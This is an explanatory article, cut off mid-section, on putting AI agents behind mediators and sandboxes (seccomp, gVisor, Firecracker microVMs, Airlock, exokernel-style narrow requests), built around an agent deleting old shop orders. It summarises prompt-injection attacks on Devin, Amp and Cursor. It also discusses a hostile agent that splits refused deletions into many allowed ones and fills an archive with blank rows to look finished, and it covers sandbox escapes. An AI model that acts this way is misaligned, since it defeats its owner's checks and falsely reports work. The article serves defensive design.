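# How to grant AI agents validated access to privileged system resources

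## What an agent asks for and why its requests need checking

An AI agent is a language model (a program that continues a text) that carries out a task by calling other programs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that act on a computer for a human user "by repeatedly calling tools in a loop". The user types a task in ordinary language, and software around the model gives it the task and a description of each available tool, such as a mail search or a shell that runs commands. The model writes a call to one of the tools. The software runs the call, adds the result to the text and returns the text to the model for the next call, until the task is done. Summarizing all recent email about an event might take a search, several retrievals and a write to disk, none of which the user specifies.

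The model produces only text. It can affect the world only through the software that runs its tool calls, so that software is a natural place to put a check. The model's input is more of a problem, because the user's task, the tool descriptions and whatever the tools return all arrive as text too, and a stranger's email ends up alongside the owner's instruction.

A resource is privileged if its misuse can harm its owner or other people. Examples include a disk, a password, the tables that control which program sees which part of memory, and the live database that a business runs on. An agent that repairs servers or cleans databases must be able to bring about changes to such resources, but it should not control them directly. The long-standing solution in computing is for the less-trusted software (the requester) to send requests to a trusted component (the mediator), which checks each one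 and then either carries it out or refuses it.

Suppose a shop keeps 2,000,000 orders in one table of its live database. The owner tells an agent to archive the 12,400 orders older than seven years and then delete them from the table. The agent first reads the shop's support tickets, because staff have left notes about the job there. Anyone can also submit a ticket through a form on the shop's website. The agent does not have the database password, so it sends its requests to a mediator that does. If all goes well, 1,987,600 orders stay in the table and the archive holds a copy of each of the others.

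### How a processor makes a program ask

Operating systems had this problem long before agents did. The textbook chapter *Mechanism* (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2019) starts with the file system, where permission checks are worthless if any program can send commands straight to the disk, because such a program can read or overwrite all of it. The processor therefore has two modes. Ordinary programs run in user mode. If one tries to command the disk, the processor raises an exception and the operating system will probably kill the program. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs in kernel mode and can do anything the hardware can do.

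A program in user mode that needs something from the disk makes a system call. It puts the number of the service it needs, along with the arguments, in agreed places and executes a special trap instruction, which jumps into the kernel and raises the privilege level at the same time. The kernel checks that the number is valid, does the work if the program is allowed to request it, and returns with an instruction that lowers the privilege level again.

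A program cannot choose where it enters the kernel. When the machine starts, the kernel sets which code the processor runs on a trap, and only kernel-mode code can change that setting. Otherwise a program could jump to the instruction just after a permission check. The kernel also has to check the arguments a program passes. For example, a program that calls the kernel to write out a buffer supplies the buffer's address. If that address points into the kernel's own memory, the kernel has to reject the call, because the program could otherwise read every other program's memory.

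A hypervisor restricts operating systems much as an operating system restricts applications. It lets several operating systems share one machine while keeping them apart, so it cannot let any of these guests control the hardware as an operating system normally would. *Xen and the Art of Virtualization* (Barham, Dragovic and colleagues, 2003) describes how the hypervisor Xen prevented this on x86 processors, which have four privilege levels, or rings. Operating systems normally run in ring 0, the most privileged, and applications in ring 3. Xen took ring 0 for itself and ran each guest in ring 1, where the processor refuses privileged instructions. The guest had to request such operations from Xen through a hypercall, which the paper compares to a system call.

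A guest can read its page tables, which map a program's addresses to physical memory, but it gives up the right to write to them. It asks Xen to make each change, and Xen checks that the guest maps only pages it owns and does not make a page table writable.

Newer processors allow a guest's kernel to run in a different ring, but the principle is the same. With hardware virtualisation, according to Oracle's *Details About Hardware Virtualization*, the kernel runs in ring 0, but in a restricted mode of the processor. Certain operations cause an exit from that mode, and Intel's processor manual specifies that an exit transfers control to an entry point that the hypervisor chooses. Guests can still use hypercalls, which Xen's current *Hypercall ABI* documentation defines as system calls to Xen. By default, only a guest's kernel-level software may issue them.

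An agent's tools already run as ordinary programs in user mode, but the kernel can't check what they ask the shop's database to do. A command to delete 12,400 orders looks much the same to the kernel as one to delete all 2,000,000, because each is a few bytes going out over a network connection. Something that can see orders and dates has to do the checking. Databases also have no trap instruction to force the agent to ask for access. The agent asks because it lacks the password, and it can skip asking if a file it can read contains a copy. In one of the attacks that Christodorescu and colleagues collect, text planted on a site such as GitHub got Devin, a coding agent, to send the secrets in its own environment to an attacker.

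### What the mediator has to be like

The standard account of a good mediator comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and many of them had to be able to write programs for it. Anderson introduced the reference monitor, an ideal component that checks every reference a running program makes to data, other programs or devices against what the program's user is authorized to access. It also checks the kind of access, so permission to read a file doesn't include permission to write to it. Any real implementation must meet three conditions.

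- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs on every reference, including those that the operating system itself makes.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test it until they are sure that it is correct.

The last condition came from experience with the operating systems of the time, which ran to 100,000 instructions or more. Nearly all of that code ran with full privilege, so a flaw anywhere in it could expose everything on the system, and Anderson thought it virtually impossible to validate code of that size.

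Attacks on agents have already shown what happens without the other two properties, tamper resistance and a check on every reference. Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, could edit its own settings file, which included the list of commands it could run without asking. An attacker tampered with the list by using text to instruct Amp to add commands, which Amp did with an ordinary file edit. In another attack that Christodorescu and colleagues describe, the code editor Cursor leaked credentials, but only where the developer had switched off the step that asks a human to confirm the agent's actions, so that check wasn't running on every reference.

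Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, turned such lessons into eight design principles (reproduced in Levchenko's 2017 lecture slides, *Principles*). Two of them matter most here. One is complete mediation, the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". This is Anderson's second condition, but Saltzer and Schroeder spell out what it requires. The rule covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, and the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Designers should also be suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed since then.

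Least privilege is the rule that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job needs. In the shop, the agent needs to read the tickets and the old orders, add rows to the archive and delete the old orders. It does not need the customers' payment details, or the power to drop a table or create new database accounts. One way to grant such limited access is through a capability, an unforgeable reference that names one resource and carries the right to use it in stated ways. According to Saltzer and Schroeder, the main benefit of least privilege is that it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also means that fewer programs hold each privilege, so there are fewer to investigate when someone misuses one.

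A system's trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must work correctly for its protections to hold, and security engineers try to keep it small. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that in many agent systems the language model is part of this base, because the system is safe only as long as the model recognises bad instructions and declines to follow them. Training can make this likely but not certain, and nobody can currently prove that a model will always enforce a policy. They give the example of a reference monitor that correctly denies access 99% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have better than even odds of getting through within 69 attempts, and real attackers do better because they can search for wordings that work.

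The mediator's decision should not depend on the agent's model. This removes the model from the trusted computing base for some guarantees, but not others. A mediator that refuses to delete any order less than seven years old protects recent orders from deletion whatever the model does. Whether the agent follows the staff's notes sensibly still depends on the model.

### Mistaken, hijacked or hostile

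There are three quite different reasons why a request might not be what the owner wants.

The agent may be trying to do the job and still get it wrong. It might reverse the date comparison, so that it deletes the 1,987,600 recent orders and keeps the 12,400 old ones. Or it might get the dates right but start deleting before the copy to the archive has finished.

The agent may have been hijacked by a prompt injection, which is text in the material it reads that it mistakes for an instruction. In the shop, an outsider might write in a ticket that the clean-up also includes every order from a certain account. The Cursor attack worked this way, through a ticket in Jira, a work-tracking system. The ticket looked harmless, but after reading it the editor leaked secrets from the code repository and cloud credentials from the developer's machine. Small changes in wording got past the model's built-in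 defences.

Much of an agent's usefulness depends on following some of the instructions in what it reads. For example, a tool's documentation has to change the agent's behaviour for the agent to learn to use the tool. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site for managing code. The agent finds that the issue depends on a second one and summarises both. The user didn't ask for the second summary, but most users would be glad of it. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish this from an attack by where the text that changed the agent's behaviour came from and how far the change goes. With current agents, it is hard to establish where the text came from.

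Finally, the agent may itself pursue something its owner did not ask for, without any mistake or outside interference. An agent whose training rewarded jobs that looked finished might delete the 12,400 orders and fill the archive with blank rows so that the counts match. Such an agent can be called "hostile", though it need not have anything like malice. It may choose its requests to get past the mediator's check, for instance by splitting one deletion that the mediator would refuse into hundreds that it would allow.

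Suppose the mediator receives a request to delete every order newer than the cut-off date. The agent may have reversed a comparison by mistake, followed instructions in a planted ticket, or pursued an aim of its own. In all three cases, the mediator receives the same operation, arguments and requester identity. It could demand a reason, but the reason would come from the same model as the request, so a mistaken agent could sincerely give a wrong one and a hostile agent would give whichever one was likely to pass. A record of what the agent has read would help somewhat more, since a suspicious ticket in it is evidence of hijacking. That evidence is weak, because an agent can read a malicious ticket, ignore it, and still get the dates wrong.

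The mediator often doesn't need to know why an agent made a bad request. Anderson used the term "malicious user" partly to avoid arguments about motive, since the defence did not need to distinguish a foreign agent from a disgruntled employee. Similarly, the kernel that Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau describe rejects a call with a bad buffer address whether the program passed the address by accident or on purpose. In the shop, a rule against deleting recent orders stops the request in all three cases.

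The cases differ, however, in how hard they test the rule. A mistaken agent isn't looking for gaps and may correct the date after a clear refusal. An agent that is controlled by an attacker, or has its own aims, can vary the request and try again. Anderson found that the systems of 1972 had some protection against accidents and almost none against deliberate penetration, so success against mistakes is poor evidence of success against the other two kinds of agent. A mediator that can't tell which kind it faces has to check each request as if the agent were hostile. Even then, a rule about dates doesn't stop an agent from deleting the right 12,400 orders before the archive holds a usable copy.

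## Choosing where to put the boundary

A rule against deleting recent orders protects the shop only if the agent can't reach the database some other way and can't alter the mediator that applies the rule. Both conditions depend on where the mediator runs. An agent that can run commands can run any code, and a hijacked or hostile one may use this to gain administrator rights in its own environment or attack the underlying kernel. The designer has to decide how much of the system the agent could take over and still not get the database password.

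### Inside the agent's own program

The software that runs the model's tool calls receives every call and its arguments before executing it. A check there is easy to write and adds almost no overhead. It can also use information that lower layers lack, such as which tool the model chose and what the user asked for.

The check fails when a permitted command starts another program. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's in-house attack team, explains that the agent's software can neither see nor control what that program does. Attackers often reach a restricted tool through a permitted one. If the shop's agent may run Python but not the database client, it can write a Python script that connects to the database directly. Blocking programs by name doesn't help much because, as *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) points out, hostile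 code can rename or reimplement a forbidden tool.

Code that the agent executes usually runs under the same user account as the mediator, so it can read the mediator's passwords and edit its settings, much as Amp edited its own list of permitted commands. The usual remedy is to ask the user to approve each action, but NVIDIA warns that people get used to the prompts and approve risky actions without reading them. An agent with a shell needs a boundary underneath it, though an in-program check may be enough for an agent that can only call a few narrow tools and can't run code.

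### At the system-call interface

A program must go through the kernel to open a file or connect to another machine, no matter what started it. Linux has two mechanisms for restricting programs at that point, and child processes inherit the restrictions from both.

With seccomp, the kernel runs a short filter on each system call that allows it, refuses it or hands it to a supervisor process for a decision. The filter receives only numbers, so when a program opens a file, the filter gets the memory address of the file's name but can't read the name. Landlock covers that case by letting a process give up access to all but certain directories. Newer versions do the same for TCP ports, the numbered endpoints of network connections. A container, such as a Docker container, adds separate views of the file system, the processes and the network, but all the containers on a machine share the machine's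 kernel.

Wang and Zheng's Sandlock combines seccomp and Landlock to confine agents on developers' own machines, and doesn't need administrator rights. It sets fixed kernel rules for anything it can decide before a program starts, such as which directories the program may read. A supervisor handles decisions that depend on run-time values. When a program tries to connect to an address, the supervisor copies the address out of the program's memory, checks the copy, and uses it to make the connection itself. If it let the original call go ahead, the kernel would read the address again, and another thread might have changed it after the check.

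Sandlock adds about 5 ms to the start of a command. In Wang and Zheng's test, the same command took about 44 times as long under Docker as under Sandlock. The Redis database ran at its normal speed under Sandlock and at about 76% of that speed under Docker. Sandlock's supervisor mainly slowed small network messages, raising their median round trip from 20 to 55 microseconds.

Other overheads measured at this level are similarly modest. *AgentBound* (2025) runs an agent's tool servers in containers, which adds roughly 150 to 400 ms at start-up and less than 1 ms per operation. *ActPlane* (2026), which enforces rules on agents at the operating-system level, slowed a replay of recorded agent actions by 1.9% with 32 rules active. It slowed compilation of the Linux kernel more, by 6.5%, because compiling makes system calls almost continuously, while an agent spends much of its time waiting for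 the model.

The weakness is that the designer must trust the host's whole kernel, and Linux is far larger than the systems Anderson already considered too big to validate. *ClawLess* (2026) counts 37 catalogued vulnerabilities for Docker over ten years, five of them above 9 on a ten-point severity scale. An agent that exploits a kernel bug gains control of the whole machine, including the supervisor and any credentials the supervisor holds. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel bugs from what Sandlock defends against, and recommend a microVM where hostile users share a machine. All ten of their checks on Sandlock's rules gave the intended result, but they covered ordinary forbidden actions, not a determined attack.

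### In a user-space kernel

gVisor puts a second kernel between the agent and the host's. This kernel, called Sentry, is an ordinary program that intercepts the agent's system calls and handles most of them itself, while a companion process called Gofer looks after files. Many bugs in the Linux kernel are then out of the agent's reach, because Linux never receives the call that would trigger them. To take over the host, the agent would typically have to break Sentry first and then find a flaw in the calls that Sentry itself makes to Linux.

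*Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation below that of a virtual machine because of those remaining calls. Sentry also has bugs of its own. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites published vulnerabilities in Sentry's network code.

*Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes healthcare agents running under gVisor, reports that the sandbox adds 2 to 5 ms to each new network connection and 20 to 40% overhead to sequential file reads. It argues that neither matters when the model takes 0.5 to 3 seconds to respond. That is convincing for an agent that reads a few files between model calls, but less convincing for one that copies a large archive.

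### At the edge of a virtual machine

A virtual machine gives the agent its own complete kernel. If the agent takes over that kernel, it controls everything inside the machine, but to escape it still has to get past the processor's virtualisation and the monitor, the host program that provides the machine's devices. A microVM is a virtual machine with a minimal kernel and only a few devices, which leaves less code for the agent to attack. The best-known microVM monitor is Firecracker, which Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) built at Amazon Web Services. *Paper Notes* (Lin, 2026) gives its headline figures as a boot time of about 125 ms and a memory overhead of about 3 MB.

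The 3 MB is for the monitor, and each guest also needs memory for its own kernel and file cache. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trains agents. One of its servers can hold up to 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs. DeepSeek uses containers for most software engineering and microVMs where security matters more, so the fourfold difference doesn't reflect overhead alone.

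Separate kernels also keep programs on the same host from slowing each other down. *Locked In, Leaked Out*, a 2025 comparison of isolation methods, measured one program's performance while up to seven others put pressure on memory. Performance fell on the bare host and under gVisor, where the programs competed for a lock in the shared kernel. A Firecracker guest was slower just after starting, then ran steadily regardless of the other programs' load.

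#### How a request leaves the machine

A guest has no real disk or network card, so it needs a way to pass requests to the host. Most guests use virtio, a standard in which a driver in the guest (the frontend) exchanges data with a device program (the backend), usually on the host. For example, the shop's agent could use virtio to send the mediator a short request from inside a microVM.

1. The driver takes a buffer in memory that both sides can access and writes the request into it.
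2. It adds a descriptor to a virtqueue, a queue that is also in shared memory. The descriptor gives the buffer's address and length, and states whether the backend is to read or write it. The driver supplies a second, writable buffer for the reply.
3. The driver signals the backend that there is work to do.
4. The backend reads the descriptor, finds the buffer and processes the request.
5. It writes its reply into the writable buffer and signals the guest.
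6. The driver reads the reply and frees or reuses the buffers.

For data that may arrive at any time, such as incoming network traffic, the driver posts empty buffers in advance and the backend fills them.

An agent that controls the guest's kernel can write any value into the descriptors, including a false address or an absurd length. The backend has to check them, just as a kernel checks the buffer address in a system call. A flaw in that check can let a malformed request give the agent access to the host, so each device the designer removes leaves one fewer program that must check requests correctly.

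*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) runs each job in a Firecracker microVM that has no network card and connects to the host only through a virtual socket device with three ports. One port carries commands from the host, another carries outgoing connections to a proxy, and the third delivers the start-up settings once and then closes. The host does all name lookups, so the guest can't use them to leak data. The guest holds only placeholders for passwords and keys, and the proxy substitutes the real values in requests to approved addresses.

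The host treats all data from the guest as hostile, even data from Tracekit Box's own helper program inside the guest. But Tracekit Box controls only whom the agent may contact and doesn't check what the agent sends them. It also doesn't record activity inside the microVM unless that activity crosses one of the ports. The first version runs Firecracker without its jailer, a wrapper that confines the Firecracker process in case a guest breaks into it.

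#### What people will put up with

*ClawLess* objects that a hardware boundary stops an agent from doing work that involves the host. This is a problem for an agent that repairs the server it runs on, so the mediator has to offer a request for each repair the agent may need. The paper also considers virtual machines infeasible in the cloud because deploying them requires high privilege. This may be true for a customer who rents a machine without the right to create virtual machines inside it, but cloud providers such as Amazon run microVMs themselves.

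Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, studied the inconvenience of sandboxes on developers' own computers by surveying 80 people online, recruited through professional contacts, a start-up community in Zurich, and forums and chat channels at Georgia Tech. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 (38%) ran them in a sandbox, 7 had stopped and 35 never had. A third of the 68 worked in security, so Prasakis expects sandbox use to be lower among developers generally. Of those who had never used a sandbox, 60% had never considered it. Among the 33 who had used one, the most common complaints were having to set everything up again, getting the network to work and sharing files.

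Prasakis built SideKernel, a microVM for Apple computers, in response to those complaints. It starts with the developer's current folder already shared and makes any network port that the agent opens available on the host. A proxy on the host adds the credentials for the model, so the microVM doesn't hold them after the first login. But sharing the folder and ports lets the agent destroy anything in that folder or offer a malicious service on one of those ports. The user can block all outside traffic except to the model, but can't allow specific other addresses.

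SideKernel and the commercial Docker Sandboxes each passed 19 of 23 tests of convenience features, and three other products passed 12. Prasakis wrote both SideKernel and the tests. Nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security, and there are no published figures for its start-up time or throughput.

### In a separate protected machine

In the microVM designs above, the mediator runs on the host, so an agent that breaks out of its microVM could reach the policy, credentials and logs together. Agents have already escaped from both containers and virtual machines. Abdollahi and colleagues designed Airlock so that the mediator survives such an escape.

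Airlock builds on OpenShell, NVIDIA's runtime for agents. The user gives policies and credentials to OpenShell's gateway, which starts a supervisor for each agent. The agent runs in a sandbox under a small process called the broker, which intercepts the agent's network calls with seccomp and limits its file access with Landlock. The broker forwards each network call to the supervisor, which checks the destination, adds any credentials and opens the real connection. The compute driver places the sandbox and the supervisor in separate runtimes, such as two containers, and blocks every other network path out of the sandbox. If those runtimes are containers on one machine, a single kernel bug can still defeat both.

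Airlock moves the agent and the supervisor into two confidential virtual machines. The hardware protects these machines' memory and processor state even from the host's operating system and hypervisor. The prototype uses Arm's version of this technology, in which trusted firmware controls what memory each machine can access.

#### What Airlock assumes and guarantees

Under the threat model, the agent fully controls its own machine, including the kernel, the broker and the drivers. The host's operating system and hypervisor may also be malicious and may work with the agent. Only the hardware, the firmware and everything in the supervisor's machine are trusted. The supervisor's machine includes a Linux kernel, so the trusted computing base is not tiny, but the agent can reach that machine only through a socket device and a file-system device.

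Both devices use the virtio steps described above, except that the backend runs in the supervisor's machine. When the machines start, the firmware checks that each machine's policy identifies the other by a hash of its initial software. It then gives both machines a region of shared memory that the host can't read, and removes any memory that the agent's machine shared with the host. Nobody can change the policies afterwards. The firmware also delivers signals between the two machines, so the host can't forge them.

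A compromised broker can invent requests, but the supervisor treats each one as untrusted and checks it. The supervisor holds the real credentials and gives the agent fake ones. The agent's entire file system comes from the supervisor's machine, where a policy engine checks file requests from every process, including those that run as administrator.

Airlock also keeps a log and copies it to an outside ledger, where anyone who breaks in later can add records but can't delete them. A new encrypted web connection has to wait until the ledger holds its record. File accesses don't wait, so an attacker who took over the supervisor's machine could erase the last few seconds of file-access records. All other protection would already have failed, because that machine enforces the policy and holds the credentials.

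#### What it costs

A signal and its reply between the two machines took a median of 9.9 microseconds, compared with 38.5 when the host relayed them. Socket throughput was 51 to 70% lower than between two processes in one machine, though very short messages were slightly faster. Most file operations lost at most 14% of their performance. The exception was writing small blocks and waiting for each to reach the disk, which had a median delay 2.5 times the baseline.

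The difference was smaller for whole tasks. When Abdollahi and colleagues ran 12 tasks six times each, the mean time rose 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. The log added another 4%, mostly by delaying each new encrypted connection by about a quarter of a second.

These figures are rough. No processor with the Arm feature was on sale, so the tests ran on a small development board that emulates it. The agent's machine had two virtual processors under Airlock, while the baseline's single machine had three, so dividing the hardware may explain some of the slowdown. The number of steps the agent took also varied, and the disk-heavy tasks even finished 4% sooner under Airlock. The experiments measured speed and didn't include attempts to break Airlock, so the case for its security rests on analysis.

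#### What it leaves out

Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks, hardware or firmware flaws, and denial of service, which the host can always cause, for example, by no longer scheduling a machine. They reduce hidden channels between the agent and the host but don't eliminate them, because the agent's machine still has to contact the host for some device settings and could encode data in the values or their timing. The log isn't a complete trace of the agent's computations.

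Airlock also doesn't determine the intent behind a permitted action, check that the agent's output is correct, or prevent misuse of a remote service that the agent is allowed to use. In the shop example, if the policy allowed a connection to the database, Airlock would transmit a command to delete all 2,000,000 orders just as it would the correct command.

### Matching the boundary to the job

Speed seldom determines which boundary to choose. A model often takes several seconds per turn, so boot time is negligible when an agent starts one microVM for a job of several minutes. It matters more if every short command gets a fresh sandbox, since an agent may run dozens of commands a minute. The start-up times for gVisor and Firecracker below are approximate and come from Wang and Zheng's comparison, except for the upper Firecracker figure, which is Lin's.

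| Where the mediator stands | What a hostile agent has to break | Main cost | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own program | Nothing, once it can run code | Close to none | A few narrow tools and no code execution, or a first check above a stronger boundary |
| System-call interface | The host's kernel | About 5 ms at start-up for Sandlock, hundreds for containers | Many short commands on a personal machine, with mistakes and simple hijacking the main worry |
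| User-space kernel | Sentry, then the host's kernel | About 200 ms at start-up, slower file reads | Untrusted code on a server that can't start virtual machines |
| Edge of a microVM | The monitor, its devices or the processor's virtualisation | About 100 to 125 ms at start-up, memory for another kernel | Possibly hostile code, on a host that the owner controls and trusts |
| Separate protected machine | The firmware, the hardware or the supervisor's machine | 7% on whole tasks in a prototype, at least half of socket throughput | A host that the owner doesn't trust, or outsiders who need proof of what the agent did |

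The shop should use a microVM. Its agent reads tickets that anyone can write, so the owner has to expect someone to hijack the agent, and a shared kernel would give the live database little protection. The owner controls the servers and has little reason to suspect the host, so the case for Airlock is much weaker, even once the hardware is on sale.

The microVM needs no network card. The host connects it to a proxy, which adds the key for the model's service to requests, and to the mediator, which runs on a different server next to the database. The database accepts connections only from the mediator. If the agent breaks out of the microVM, it gains control of the host and access to the model key, but not the database password. It can send the mediator any request, as it already could from inside the microVM. But if the mediator passed on any database command it received, the agent wouldn't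 need the password.

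## Deciding which requests the agent can make

The shop's mediator could accept any database command, or only a few requests that each do one job. Operating system designers face a similar choice with disks. They could let a program ask the kernel to write certain bytes to a particular disk block, or to append a line to a file.

If a program asks the kernel to append to a file, the kernel has to find the file, check the program's permission, choose a free block, write the data and update the file's recorded length. All of that code is in the trusted computing base, and a bug in it can damage anyone's files. If the program instead asks to write a block, the kernel only has to check that the block belongs to the program. The program does the rest, and its mistakes can damage only its own files. But the kernel then can't enforce rules about files. For example, it can't let a program add to a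 log without also letting it erase the log, because both are just block writes.

Unix builds files into the kernel, and programs use them through high-level requests. Engler (1998), in *The Exokernel Operating System Architecture*, credits this approach with keeping programs independent of hardware details, giving programmers a lot of working code they don't have to write, and letting the kernel control every use of the disk. He objects that the kernel's designers have to anticipate every program's needs. For example, a database can often predict which data it will need next, but it has to use the kernel's general-purpose rule for what to keep in memory.

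### The exokernel

*Exokernel* (Engler, Kaashoek and O'Toole, 1995) takes the low-level approach about as far as it can go. An exokernel tracks who owns each hardware resource, guards its use and takes it back when necessary, but leaves programs to manage it. Library operating systems, which are unprivileged code inside each program, implement files and virtual memory. A program can replace its library without endangering other programs.

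It does this with little overhead by using secure bindings, which separate the decision to grant access from each later use. In Aegis, the 1995 prototype, a binding to a page of memory works as follows.

1. The program requests a page. Aegis records the owner and the capabilities that allow reading and writing.
2. The program uses an address that is missing from the processor's translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small table that maps addresses to physical memory. Aegis passes the resulting exception to the program.
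3. The program finds the address in its own page table and asks Aegis to install the mapping, presenting its capability.
4. Aegis checks that the capability allows the requested access and installs the mapping.
5. The processor applies the mapping on later accesses without involving Aegis.

Aegis doesn't need to know what the program keeps in the page. Engler and colleagues describe three ways to implement secure bindings:

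- **Hardware.** The TLB is one example. Another is a display system that tags each pixel with its owner, so that a program can draw directly in its own window.
- **Cached bindings.** The TLB is small, so Aegis keeps up to 4,096 more mappings in memory and can reinstall them without asking the program.
- **Downloaded code.** A program gives the kernel a small function to run on certain events, such as a filter that recognises the program's incoming network messages. The kernel has to check this code first, or a dishonest filter could claim another program's messages.

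A secure binding stores the result of an earlier access check, and Saltzer and Schroeder warned against relying on such stored results. When an exokernel withdraws a memory page, it therefore has to remove every stored mapping to that page and cancel any pending device transfers that would use it.

Most operating systems take memory back without telling the program, but an exokernel usually sends the program a request first, which Engler and colleagues call visible revocation. The program chooses a page it can spare, saves the contents and frees the page. If it doesn't cooperate, the kernel sets a deadline, such as 50 microseconds. If the program misses the deadline, the kernel follows an abort protocol in which it breaks the binding by force, records the loss and notifies the program. Engler and colleagues decided against killing the program because most programmers find hard deadlines difficult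 to reason about. A mediator could withdraw an agent's access in the same order, first warning the agent so that it can stop at a sensible point, then cutting off access without needing its cooperation.

#### Why disks were difficult

*Application Performance and Flexibility on Exokernel Systems* (Kaashoek, Engler and colleagues, 1997) describes Xok, a second exokernel, built for Intel computers. The disk was its hardest problem because each program could invent its own file format, so the kernel couldn't tell from a file's bookkeeping data which blocks the file owned.

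The disk system XN was the fourth design its developers tried. The first attached a permission to each block, which required either a second disk access or awkward block sizes. The second used bookkeeping data that described itself, but this took up too much space. The third used a fixed language for describing formats, which couldn't cover the variety of file systems. In XN, each file system's developer supplies a function that lists the blocks a piece of bookkeeping data points to. When a program wants to add a block to a file, XN runs the function on the existing data, makes the change on a copy and runs the function on the copy. It accepts the change only if the new list is the old list plus that block.

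XN protects ownership, but it doesn't ensure that files in the same Unix directory have different names. The group's Unix-like file system needed a further check for that, which took less than 100 lines of code. Programs that share data but distrust each other still need such rules, even when their requests are low-level.

#### What the experiments measured

The 1995 paper compared Aegis and its library with Ultrix, a mature Unix system, on the same hardware. On the fastest of the three machines, Aegis took 1.5 microseconds to pass an exception to a program, while Ultrix took 130 to 154. Sending a short message between processes through a pipe took 14.2 microseconds on Aegis and 199 on Ultrix. Ultrix was slightly faster at protecting 100 pages of memory at once, and multiplying two matrices took almost the same time on both. Aegis offered fewer features and had no real users yet.

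In the 1997 paper's tests of whole programs, a series of eleven ordinary Unix jobs, such as unpacking, copying and compiling source code, took 41 seconds on Xok and about 60 on two widely used Unix systems. One of those, OpenBSD, took 51 seconds with the same type of file system as Xok, so about half of the gain came from the file system. A web server written for Xok delivered small documents eight times as fast as the best result on OpenBSD, although that test didn't include XN.

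Protection added little to the running time. Removing XN and the other extra protection calls cut the number of system calls from 300,000 to 81,000, but the total time fell only from 41.1 to 39.7 seconds. Kaashoek and colleagues concluded that programs benefited mainly from controlling slow operations such as disk access, not from faster system calls. The design took effort, since most of the major interfaces went through several versions over several years.

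#### Xen's simpler disk

Xen, as Barham and colleagues describe it, gives each guest a virtual disk that is simpler than a real one. The guest asks for a block by its position on this disk. Xen checks the guest's permission and translates the position into a physical disk location. It doesn't need information about files because each guest has its own region. Kaashoek and colleagues couldn't use this solution because their programs shared files, and each file would have needed its own region. They also object that virtual machines hide useful information. For example, the hypervisor can't detect when a guest no longer needs a page.

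### From disk blocks to orders

Ownership is usually enough to decide whether a program may write a disk block, but not which of the shop's orders may be deleted. All the orders belong to the same owner, who wants to delete only old orders that have been archived. The mediator therefore needs requests that show it the orders' dates and let it check the archive.

Agents commonly act through a shell, typed tools or a browser. A shell command can start any installed program, and its effect often depends on files and settings that don't appear in the command. *CARE* (2026) checks shell commands before they run, using their syntax and meaning, the file paths involved and evidence of risk. A typed tool is a named operation whose arguments have declared types, such as a date. In a browser, the agent clicks and types, and the same click may open an order or delete it, depending on what the page shows.

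A shell gives an agent as much freedom as an exokernel gives a program, but shell commands are much harder to check than exokernel requests such as block writes, because a shell command can be a whole program, while a block write names one block and one operation. A database command in SQL, the standard language for querying and changing databases, can also be a whole program.

#### Why free SQL is hard to check

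With a cut-off date of 7 October 2019, the correct deletion is short:

```sql
DELETE FROM orders WHERE placed_on < '2019-10-07';
```

In a command that deletes old orders by date, changing `<` to `>=` deletes the recent orders instead. A mediator could require the correct comparison, but an agent could still add `OR account_id = 812` after it or call a stored function that deletes something else. The agent could also first change the dates on recent orders, so that the correct command deletes them.

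The simplest fix is to ban whole types of command. *AgentNLQ* (2026), which turns plain-language questions into SQL, blocks every command that would change the database. This suits an agent that only answers questions, but it would prevent the shop's clean-up.

The database's own access rights are more useful, and *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends them for generated SQL. Ordinary rights would let the agent delete from the orders table but not change dates. Some databases, including PostgreSQL, can also limit deletion to rows that meet a condition. That would make it much safer to let the agent write its own SQL here, but someone has to write suitable conditions for every table the agent can change.

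#### What a narrow request does

Suppose the mediator instead offers `delete_archived_orders(before)`. The mediator refuses any date less than seven years ago. For an earlier date, it runs a fixed command that deletes orders older than that date if the archive holds a matching copy. The agent supplies only the date, so it can't reverse the comparison, and a planted ticket can't add an account to the deletion. A second request, `archive_orders(before)`, has the mediator do the copying, so the agent can't fill the archive with blank rows.

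The narrow version moves the risk into the mediator. If the programmer reverses the comparison there, every agent that calls the tool will delete the wrong orders. But the programmer can test one fixed command thoroughly before anyone uses it, which isn't possible for every command an agent might write.

It is also less flexible. If the owner later wants to keep old orders with open warranty claims, the tool cannot exclude them, and someone has to write a new tool or add an argument. After enough additions for customers, products and regions, the tool becomes a query language that is again hard to check. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) objects that predefined queries require developers to predict all the data that future tasks will need. Engler made essentially the same complaint about Unix.

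### Attaching permissions to resources

A shop with dozens of tools would have to repeat its rule about recent orders in each one and for every web page where an agent can manage orders. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) instead attaches permissions to the resource, so the same permission applies however the agent reaches it.

A permission in AC4A combines a set of resources with an action. The resources form a tree. In a calendar, for example, years contain months and months contain days, so `Year(2026)::Month(June)` with the action `read` lets an agent read any day in June 2026. Each application defines its own tree and actions, and supplies two functions.

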